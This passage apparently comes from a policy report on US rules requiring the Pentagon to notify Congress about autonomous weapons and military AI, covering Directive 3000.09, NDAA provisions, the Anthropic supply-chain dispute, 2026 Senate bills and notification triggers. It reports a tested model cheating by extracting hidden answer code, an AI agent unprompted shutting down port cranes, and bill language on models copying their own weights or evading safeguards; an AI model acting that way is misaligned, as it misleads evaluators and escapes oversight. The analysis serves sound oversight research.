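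Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 version also exempted semi-autonomous weapons, including those designed to kill people. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, so it is especially easy to apply too broadly to weapons that rely on software, because an update can add a new mode. The 2023 directive partly addresses this. Commanders need approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that the exemption doesn't cover, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, though the directive doesn't require anyone to send that record to Congress.

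In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. A waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it was unclear in February 2023 whether any weapon had ever gone through the senior review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet the new version was meant to encourage commanders and project managers, who would now know what they had to do to get a weapon approved, even though it might look like more regulation.

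### Three duties to inform Congress

Congress added reporting duties in three successive versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251*, enacted in December 2023, requires a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes the directive. A year later, while officials were still saying little about which weapons they had reviewed, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* added an annual report, as DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments of autonomous weapons* describes. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, now section 130g of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, added a duty to report individual waivers. In all three cases, the information goes to the armed services and appropriations committees.

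| Provision | When it applies | What the committees receive | Deadline | Wording on a replacement for the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251 | The Pentagon modifies the directive | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change | None |
| Section 1066 | Every year until the end of 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, refused, excused by waiver or still have under review | 31 December, starting in 2025 | "any successor document" |
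| Section 130g | The Pentagon issues a waiver under the directive | Written notice of the reason, the system and how long the waiver should last | 30 days after the waiver | "any successor directive" |

None of these provisions requires advance notice to Congress. With thirty days to report, the military could use a new weapon in an emergency for weeks before the committees learned that it had skipped review. If the weapon killed a named militant, the 48-hour rule in section 130f would apply, but the notice would cover the operation, not the missing review.

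Section 1066 requires a report on the "approval and deployment" of lethal autonomous weapons, but none of its four lists has to include where the military has deployed a weapon or how many it has. The lists also leave out weapons exempt from review, such as automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. A fifth list, of weapons that the Pentagon has decided don't need review, would cover these and take little extra work, since officials are supposed to record those decisions anyway. In the 2026 act, Congress instead extended the lists to cover weapons that fail legal reviews and waivers of those reviews.

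It's unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the first annual report, due by 31 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated almost three months after the deadline, describes the requirement without mentioning whether a report had arrived. *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, June 2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive. Neither source proves a breach, because the committees could have received a report that the public has never seen. The report must be unclassified, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, and the Pentagon may put sensitive details in a classified annex.

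### Rewriting the directive

All three duties depend on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

Suppose a revised directive lets commanders use the tank-hunting drone without senior review wherever they believe there are no civilians. The deputy secretary would then have no review to waive, so section 130g would require no notice. The drone wouldn't belong on any of the section 1066 lists either, because senior officials wouldn't have reviewed, approved or refused it, or waived a required review. Congress would get one briefing about the new policy under section 251, but might then hear nothing about the drones fielded under it. The Pentagon would have avoided further notice without breaching any of the three provisions.

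A revision could also keep the review but change who carries it out. The first list in section 1066 covers weapons approved by "senior defense officials" under the directive. If the Pentagon let a programme manager approve the drone, it could argue that the drone no longer belonged on the list.

The Pentagon could also replace waivers with something under another name. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of weapons and sensors used against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials will give "interim, conditional or time-limited approvals" when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, so troops can use a system before the paperwork is finished. There are good reasons for this when enemy drones are attacking a base, and the memorandum isn't evidence that anyone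 wanted to avoid section 130g. But if a new directive gave autonomous weapons similar interim approvals, they would serve much the same purpose as waivers without falling under section 130g, which covers only waivers.

The words "any successor directive" in section 130g keep the duty to report waivers in force if the Pentagon replaces the directive named in the law, even if the new one has a different number and title. When the Pentagon updates a directive, it may formally cancel the old version, as it did with this one in 2023. Without those words, a lawyer could argue that cancelling the named directive also ended the duty.

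It doesn't require the successor to have the same definitions or review, or any waivers. It also doesn't help if the Pentagon cancels the directive without replacing it. If the replacement is a memorandum or a handbook, a lawyer could argue that it isn't a "directive". Section 1066 avoids this dispute by referring to any successor "document".

Section 251 doesn't mention successor directives, so the Pentagon could claim that issuing a new directive under another number isn't a "modification" of Directive 3000.09. That argument would be weak, because Congress passed section 251 less than a year after the Pentagon cancelled and reissued the directive, and probably had that sort of change in mind.

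Congress could put the directive's requirements into law, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions. The Pentagon then couldn't narrow them on its own. But a statutory definition of an autonomous weapon may become outdated and is hard to amend. Agreeing on a definition would also be difficult. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

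Congress could instead fix only the notification trigger in law. The Pentagon could still change its review process, but it would have to notify Congress whenever it fielded a weapon that would have needed senior review under the directive of 25 January 2023 and hadn't had it.

The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance. A 2021 memorandum set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published by GAO in October 2026, of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The director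 of the review noted that the principles come from a memorandum, which has less force than a department instruction. Some officials may also not have had the help they needed, because the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten positions authorised for the office that helps teach staff about the principles.

### Models that are not weapons

The directive doesn't cover autonomous systems that aren't "weapon systems", or any autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". The AI agent that shut down a port's cranes in the earlier example would therefore need no senior review, however much damage it could do.

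The same is probably true of most general-purpose models that the Pentagon uses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the AI company Anthropic has stated that national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Service adds that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

Suppose a model reads drone footage and intercepted messages and gives an officer a ranked list of 50 buildings to bomb. The officer approves 40 of them, and pilots drop guided bombs. The model isn't a weapon, so the Pentagon can say that the directive doesn't cover it. Even if the model, the officer and the bombs together counted as a weapon system, that system wouldn't need the senior review, because the directive classes a weapon that suggests and ranks targets as semi-autonomous as long as an operator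 makes the final choice. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for making that choice, so an officer who spent ten seconds on each building could still count as the person who selected it. Critics could argue that such haste violates the general duty to allow "appropriate" human judgment, but only if the directive applied.

If a model were connected directly to a weapon and could pick a building and launch the attack itself, with no officer choosing the target, the combined system would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. It would then need senior approval unless an exemption applied.

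Senator Ruben Gallego raised this gap in a letter to Hegseth, asking how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from "AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, which is separate from the directive, without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Section 251 didn't require a briefing on the new doctrine because it covers only changes to Directive 3000.09.

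WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) describes section 1533 of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethics. The Congressional Research Service therefore slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in April 2026 that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. But Congress didn't ask for a list of prohibited uses, and it again left the Pentagon to write the standards.

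### The framework of October 2024

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) filled part of the gap in October 2024. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* applied to AI used in national security systems, including AI that contractors developed or used on an agency's behalf. It left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

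The framework prohibited agencies outright from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. It allowed some other uses only under certain conditions. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates.

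The framework allowed a second category, "high-impact" uses, with safeguards. This category covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights or safety. The framework listed uses presumed to qualify, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist and malicious software that lets AI rewrite code in risky ways without human oversight, spread by itself or disrupt critical infrastructure. The port agent could well have met the description of such software, so the framework might have covered an operation that the directive left out.

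Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to follow safeguards including testing and human oversight, much like those memorandum M-25-21 later set for civilian agencies. It also had to arrange an independent evaluation where practicable. Each agency sent the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact uses.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for a particular system, but not the prohibitions. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing, either on grounds close to those in M-25-21 or because the safeguard would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it. Toh (2025) calls this "sweeping discretion" in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. As under M-25-21, no outside body had to agree.

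The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments where appropriate also had to publish the total number of waivers each year and how many were still active. The public could have seen from these totals whether waivers were becoming routine, but not which systems they covered.

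Congress was due to receive more detail, but less quickly. Civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver, with its scope and justification, in annual reporting under a 2007 law that already required them to report to congressional committees. Because this reporting was annual, a committee might learn of a waiver only after it had expired. The framework also let the officers withhold details to protect intelligence sources and methods.

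The Biden policy made agencies report waivers to the White House faster than under any rule in section 130g, but no statute required them to have the safeguards or to report waivers. President Trump could therefore rescind the policy without a vote in Congress, and he did so in June 2026, as New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026) reports.

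## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a new presidential memorandum and the bills of 2026

When President Trump rescinded the Biden policy in June 2026, the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, which had tried to restrict military use of its models by contract. Anthropic lost much of that dispute, and Trump's replacement policy makes it harder for other suppliers to keep similar restrictions. Three Democratic senators have proposed setting limits by law instead.

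### The dispute

In January 2026 the Pentagon instructed its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including its most sensitive military and intelligence work. This would have covered autonomous weapons, because neither Congress nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits them.

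Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This label lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from defense contracts and subcontracts.

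Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck one down on 27 August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against a critic. That designation rested on a statute about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

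The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation under this statute, though it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

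The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result, even if the model's maker meant no harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, as Lin had. The majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

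The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the 2018 statute requires it to take before excluding a company. The court called this "harmless error" and let the exclusion stand. A mandatory notification rule may likewise not protect anyone unless the law also specifies what happens when the government ignores it.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case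 because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why a contract is a weak limit

Anthropic's restrictions applied only to its own models. If the Pentagon wanted a model for mass surveillance, it could buy one from a supplier that didn't object. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

A supplier may also be unable to tell whether the military is keeping its promises. During the litigation the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model, ClaudeGov, after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company with no access to a classified network can't readily check what officers ask its model to do there. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the D.C. Circuit accepted refusals as evidence of a supply chain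 risk. The same paper notes that Anthropic had resolved those refusals.

The ruling also makes it riskier for a company to set any limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could now use this power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Even a company that resists this pressure can drop its limits in the next round of negotiations without anyone having to tell Congress.

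Some people think a company shouldn't set such limits. Military commanders answer to an elected president, and Congress controls their money, but voters neither elect nor can remove the managers of a company that can veto an operation. Troops who depend on a model also need to know that it will work. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses.

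Leon Panetta, the former CIA director who cancelled the agency's programme with Blackwater, is among the former national security officials who told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A simpler defence is that a company's refusal to sell its product for some purpose doesn't stop the government from using another company's product instead.

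The democratic objection is a good reason not to leave these decisions to companies permanently, but it supports having Congress write the limits rather than removing them. A promise to use AI only for "lawful" purposes restricts the Pentagon no more than the law already does, and Congress has so far left most of the rules for military AI to the Pentagon itself.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

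On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11. It replaced Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the framework that banned some uses of AI outright.

The White House replaced those bans with general principles. National security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The Biden framework prohibited particular uses even where no other law did. The new wording adds little to existing law, because the only surveillance it bans is unauthorised or unlawful. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

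Some of the old safeguards could return. NSPM-11 gave the Office of Management and Budget and a committee on national security systems 90 days to write a governance policy with its own reporting requirements. That policy should follow memorandum M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so it might again require testing before use and written waivers. But NSPM-11 does not require the reports to go to Congress. The president also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public may not see all the rules.

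**Contracts.** One of the memorandum's principles is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the military depends on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, officials must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the principles. A supplier that kept insisting on restrictions like Anthropic's would risk losing its contracts, though the word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal wouldn't be enough.

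The duty to end contracts also covers subcontractors. If an aerospace firm sold the Air Force a planning tool that runs on a disfavoured company's model, the Air Force would have to end the disfavoured company's part in the work, even though it had never bought anything from that company directly. The executive wrote this rule for its own suppliers, and few of the notification rules that bind the executive extend as far down the supply chain.

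The head of an agency can make exceptions for up to a year, for example for testing or a critical mission. They must report each exception personally and in writing, within 30 days, to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. An exception would mean that an agency needs a model whose maker fails the administration's own standards. The defence committees would presumably want to know this, but they would have to learn it from the press or the company unless the agency chose to tell them. The same is true if an agency ends a contract because the supplier objected to a use.

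The memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the revision could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. Tan argued in July for a narrower update of the directive's definitions.

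It's unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, since it seems not to have publicly announced a new directive by late November. If it did, section 251 required it to brief the defence committees by early October. Such briefings are usually private, so the lack of news about one is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Each annual revision would require another briefing.

### Slotkin's bill

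Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), numbered S. 4113, on 17 March, two weeks after Hegseth's designation of Anthropic. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI in three ways:

1. to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon;
2. to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from;
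3. to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The second and third overlap with the uses that Anthropic refused, but would apply to every supplier's models. The phrase about the origin of the data matters because commercial brokers sell agencies personal information that the agencies might otherwise need a warrant to collect. The bill also bans using AI solely to monitor or target constitutionally protected activities. It doesn't bind the FBI or the CIA, so those agencies could do the same analysis.

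The defence secretary could waive only the third prohibition, and would have to make the decision personally. Each waiver or renewal could last up to a year, with no limit on the number of renewals. The secretary would have to certify to the armed services and appropriations committees that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result the commander didn't intend than trained human operators doing an equivalent job in equivalent conditions.

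This is an unusually concrete standard for a waiver, and meeting it would take a lot of testing. Suppose trained crews attack the wrong target once in every 100 engagements. A weapon with the same error rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 300 tests without a mistake, so the Pentagon would need about 300 flawless tests to be 95 per cent confident that the weapon's error rate is no higher than the crews'. But the bill doesn't set a level of confidence, so the secretary could certify a weapon after far fewer tests.

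The standard also doesn't account for scale. A weapon that has the same error rate as a crew but attacks 20 times as many targets will make 20 times as many mistakes. Because the bill measures error against the commander's intention, an unlawful attack that the commander intended would count as a success.

The secretary would have to notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver to formally develop or field a weapon. The secretary would also have to notify Congress within five days of any change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment that made it substantially different from what the waiver covered. Each notice would have to include the test results, the intended time and place of use, and the procedures for switching the weapon off.

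These notices depend on a waiver, which the Pentagon needs only if a weapon lacks "appropriate" human judgment and supervision. The bill doesn't define that phrase, which leaves the executive to interpret it. Under Directive 3000.09, a commander can exercise appropriate judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. If the Pentagon read Slotkin's bill the same way, it could field the tank-hunting drone without a waiver and wouldn't have to notify Congress. Defining human supervision in the bill might close this gap.

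Slotkin's bill does account for changes to the directive. It would require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 "dated January 25, 2023", so a looser version issued in 2026 wouldn't change the legal standard. But it would also preserve the 2023 directive's exemptions and its waiver for urgent military need.

### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026) followed on 2 June. It covers far more of the military's AI than the first bill and would give Congress much of its information in advance. The table compares the two bills' notification rules.

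| Part | Slotkin's bill | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Department of Defense | The Department of Defense, with a duty on suppliers of frontier models to report incidents to it |
| What act counts | Waiving the limit on autonomous weapons, or substantially changing a weapon that has a waiver | First using a category of "high-consequence" AI in operations; fielding a weapon that the bill's ban exempts; discovering an incident |
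| Threshold | Lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment and supervision | Listed categories, including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations and autonomous weapons |
| Clock | 5 days after the waiver or change | 15 days before first use; 30 days before fielding; 7 days after learning of an incident |
| Recipients | "Congress", with the certificate going to the armed services and appropriations committees | The armed services committees, plus the appropriations committees for weapon certificates |
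| Exceptions and waivers | The secretary may waive one of the three prohibitions for a year at a time | In extraordinary circumstances, notice of first use may come up to 48 hours afterwards |
| Consequence of breach | None stated | None stated |

Gillibrand's list would cover two systems that existing rules don't. The first is a model that gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to bomb, which would count as support for lethal targeting even though it isn't a weapon. The second is an AI agent in a foreign port's network, which would count if its work is "intended or reasonably likely" to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. If the agent shut down the port's cranes unprompted, a lawyer could argue under section 395 that nobody had intended it to. Gillibrand's wording would also require the unit to consider what the agent was likely to do without an order.

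A senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each high-consequence application before the military used it in operations. The official would check that the application had passed realistic tests and a legal review, and that operators could override it.

The notice to Congress is narrower than this approval, because it is due before the "initial operational deployment of a category" of application. If "support for lethal targeting" is one category, the Pentagon could say that it had deployed the category long ago and owed no notice for the next model. The bill requires a notice to describe "the application" and name those accountable for it, which suggests that Gillibrand meant to require notice for each application. Deleting "a category of" would probably settle the question.

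**Autonomous weapons.** The bill would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons. It would exempt certain defensive systems supervised by an operator, weapons that intercept surface-to-air missiles, and non-lethal weapons such as jammers aimed at equipment. The secretary would have to certify each exempt system to Congress 30 days before fielding it.

The bill also requires that certificate for semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines to include ordinary "fire and forget" homing missiles. The committees could receive a lot of paperwork about weapons nobody worries about. Read literally, the bill would also stop the military from firing missiles already in service until the secretary had certified them.

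For any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would need a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The resolution would automatically leave any committee that didn't act on it within 20 days. In the Senate, a ten-hour limit on debate would prevent a minority from blocking the vote. Approval would expire after three years. This is the kind of authorisation rule O'Keefe proposes.

The main difficulty is that the ban includes development, so the Pentagon would have to ask for approval before it had built anything to test. Congress would therefore be judging only a plan. O'Keefe's scheme avoids this problem by exempting testing.

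**Incidents at suppliers.** The Pentagon would have to put a reporting clause in its contracts with companies that supply frontier models. A company would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an attempt by the model to copy its own weights out. It would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and previously undisclosed behaviour that it considers materially concerning, such as deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action or a marked rise in hacking ability. The secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

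Congress could thus learn of a model's dangerous behaviour within two weeks of its discovery, even if the military had not yet used the model in an operation. The existing statutes on drones and cyber operations require no such notice. The clause would bind only companies that supply a model the secretary has designated as "frontier", but those companies would have to report incidents involving any of their AI models or systems. The Pentagon could therefore limit how many companies must report by designating few models.

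**Surveillance.** The bill bans several kinds of analysis of people in the United States, including risk scores, watchlists and maps of their contacts. To prevent avoidance, it also bans AI analysis of purchased, public or leaked data for the "primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections. The Boland Amendment of 1982 used a similar test of purpose, and the Reagan administration claimed a different purpose. The Pentagon could do the same by saying that it bought the data to save time.

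### Schiff's bill

Senator Adam Schiff's bill of 8 June, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697; U.S. Senate, 2026), deals with the design of weapons. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers a system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without a human operator. Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can both select and engage targets, so the bill's definition covers many more systems.

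With some exceptions, the bill would write into law senior review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or attack targets. The targeting list would need review if the model were part of a weapon system, but the Pentagon could dispute that it was. The bill also defines AI that others use "on behalf of" the department, or share with it, as a "covered" capability, so it could apply to contractors and allies, whom most of the older statutes do not cover.

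One rule would bar an unmanned weapon from choosing new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operators. One of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy is that it lets weapons keep fighting when enemies jam their radio links. The rule would limit the damage from a malfunctioning weapon that nobody can call back, but it would also make jamming a more effective defence against American drones.

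Schiff's bill would tie weapon design to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025. Fixing the date, like Slotkin's reference to the 2023 directive, would stop the department from weakening a legal standard by editing its own policy.

### The annual defence bill

All three bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their provisions have a better chance of passing as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which is how Congress imposed each of the Pentagon's existing duties to report on autonomous weapons. Trump signed the most recent of these, section 130g, as part of the law for fiscal 2026.

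The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act on 4 June after arguments over the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines, as Williams (2026) reports in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

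In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls total defence spending the hardest dispute, followed by how Congress should respond to renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the authorisation and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends in early January 2027, the defence bill will lapse along with the three AI bills, and a Democratic Congress will have to start again.

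Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon wants this, and Hegseth has ordered plans for a similar command by October 2027. The president can create one himself and need only notify Congress within 60 days, but the independent budget and buying powers Hegseth has described may require legislation.

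Congress could therefore grant those powers on condition that the new command reports each autonomous weapon it fields, with the money stopping if the reports stop. As drafted, section 917 would also give the command authority over operational testing. The organisation most eager to use autonomous weapons would then help produce the test results that senior reviewers, and any certificate under Slotkin's bill, would depend on.

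## What should set the duty off: capability, use, permissions or effects

The Senate bills of 2026 would mostly require notice of what the military does with AI. The European Union regulates general-purpose models by the amount of computing used to train them, and AI companies rate how dangerous their own models are. A legislature could base a notification rule on use, training compute, danger ratings or the access that officials give a system. The table compares five possible triggers.

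| Trigger | Who controls the fact | How fast it ages | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Within a few years | Train with less computing and spend more on each answer |
| Measured capability | Whoever runs and scores the test | Within months | Choose a favourable way to score the test |
| Developer's danger level | The developer | Whenever the developer rewrites its scale | Delay the rating or redefine it |
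| Use | The government | Slowly | Give the work another name |
| Permissions | The government, though computer records show it | Slowly | Have a person approve every step without looking |

The most important feature of a trigger is who decides whether it has been met. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the governor's request, warns from the experience of an earlier AI rule in New York that letting regulated parties alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to widespread "null compliance", where hardly anyone reports anything. A government that decides in secret whether it must notify its own legislature is in the same position, so a good trigger should leave evidence that others can check.

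### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, points out that developers decide the approximate amount before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared across companies.

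A fixed threshold for training compute covers more models over time. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, and projects tens to hundreds of models above such thresholds by 2030. A better model also doesn't always need more training compute. According to Epoch AI, the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on improving the model after its initial training.

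Developers can also use less computing to train a model and more to run it, for example by letting it reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer usually cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of about 100. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training but might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A company with millions of customers could hardly afford to make every answer 1,000 times more expensive, but a military unit trying to break into a single port might be able to.

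*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. This makes sense for regulating developers. It is much less useful for informing a legislature about what its government is doing, because a model's training compute is the same whether a ministry uses the model to summarise minutes or to attack a port.

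### Measured capability

A rule could instead apply to models that perform above a certain level in tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts.

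| How the cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

If a law required a ministry to notify the legislature before deploying any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would require notice under two of these methods but not under METR's standard one. Specifying the standard method in the law wouldn't settle whether notice was required, because 24 hours is well inside the range of 5 to 40 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

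A rule about danger could arguably count cheating as success, because a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown a skill that legislators would want to know about. But doing so gives a result of over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Other evidence led METR to believe the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

A four-hour threshold would avoid the dispute, because GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds it by every method, even at the bottom of both intervals. But METR estimated only 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, so a threshold between the two models' estimates would soon cover every new frontier model. Legislators would then learn little more from a notice than that the ministry had bought a recent model.

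Whoever sets up a test can also influence the result without lying, for example through the wording of the instructions, which METR believes affects how often a model cheats. And the tester may depend on the developer. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

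OpenAI has since proposed a different measure, perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare models. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the company saw "transformative" abilities in hacking and mathematics emerge below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

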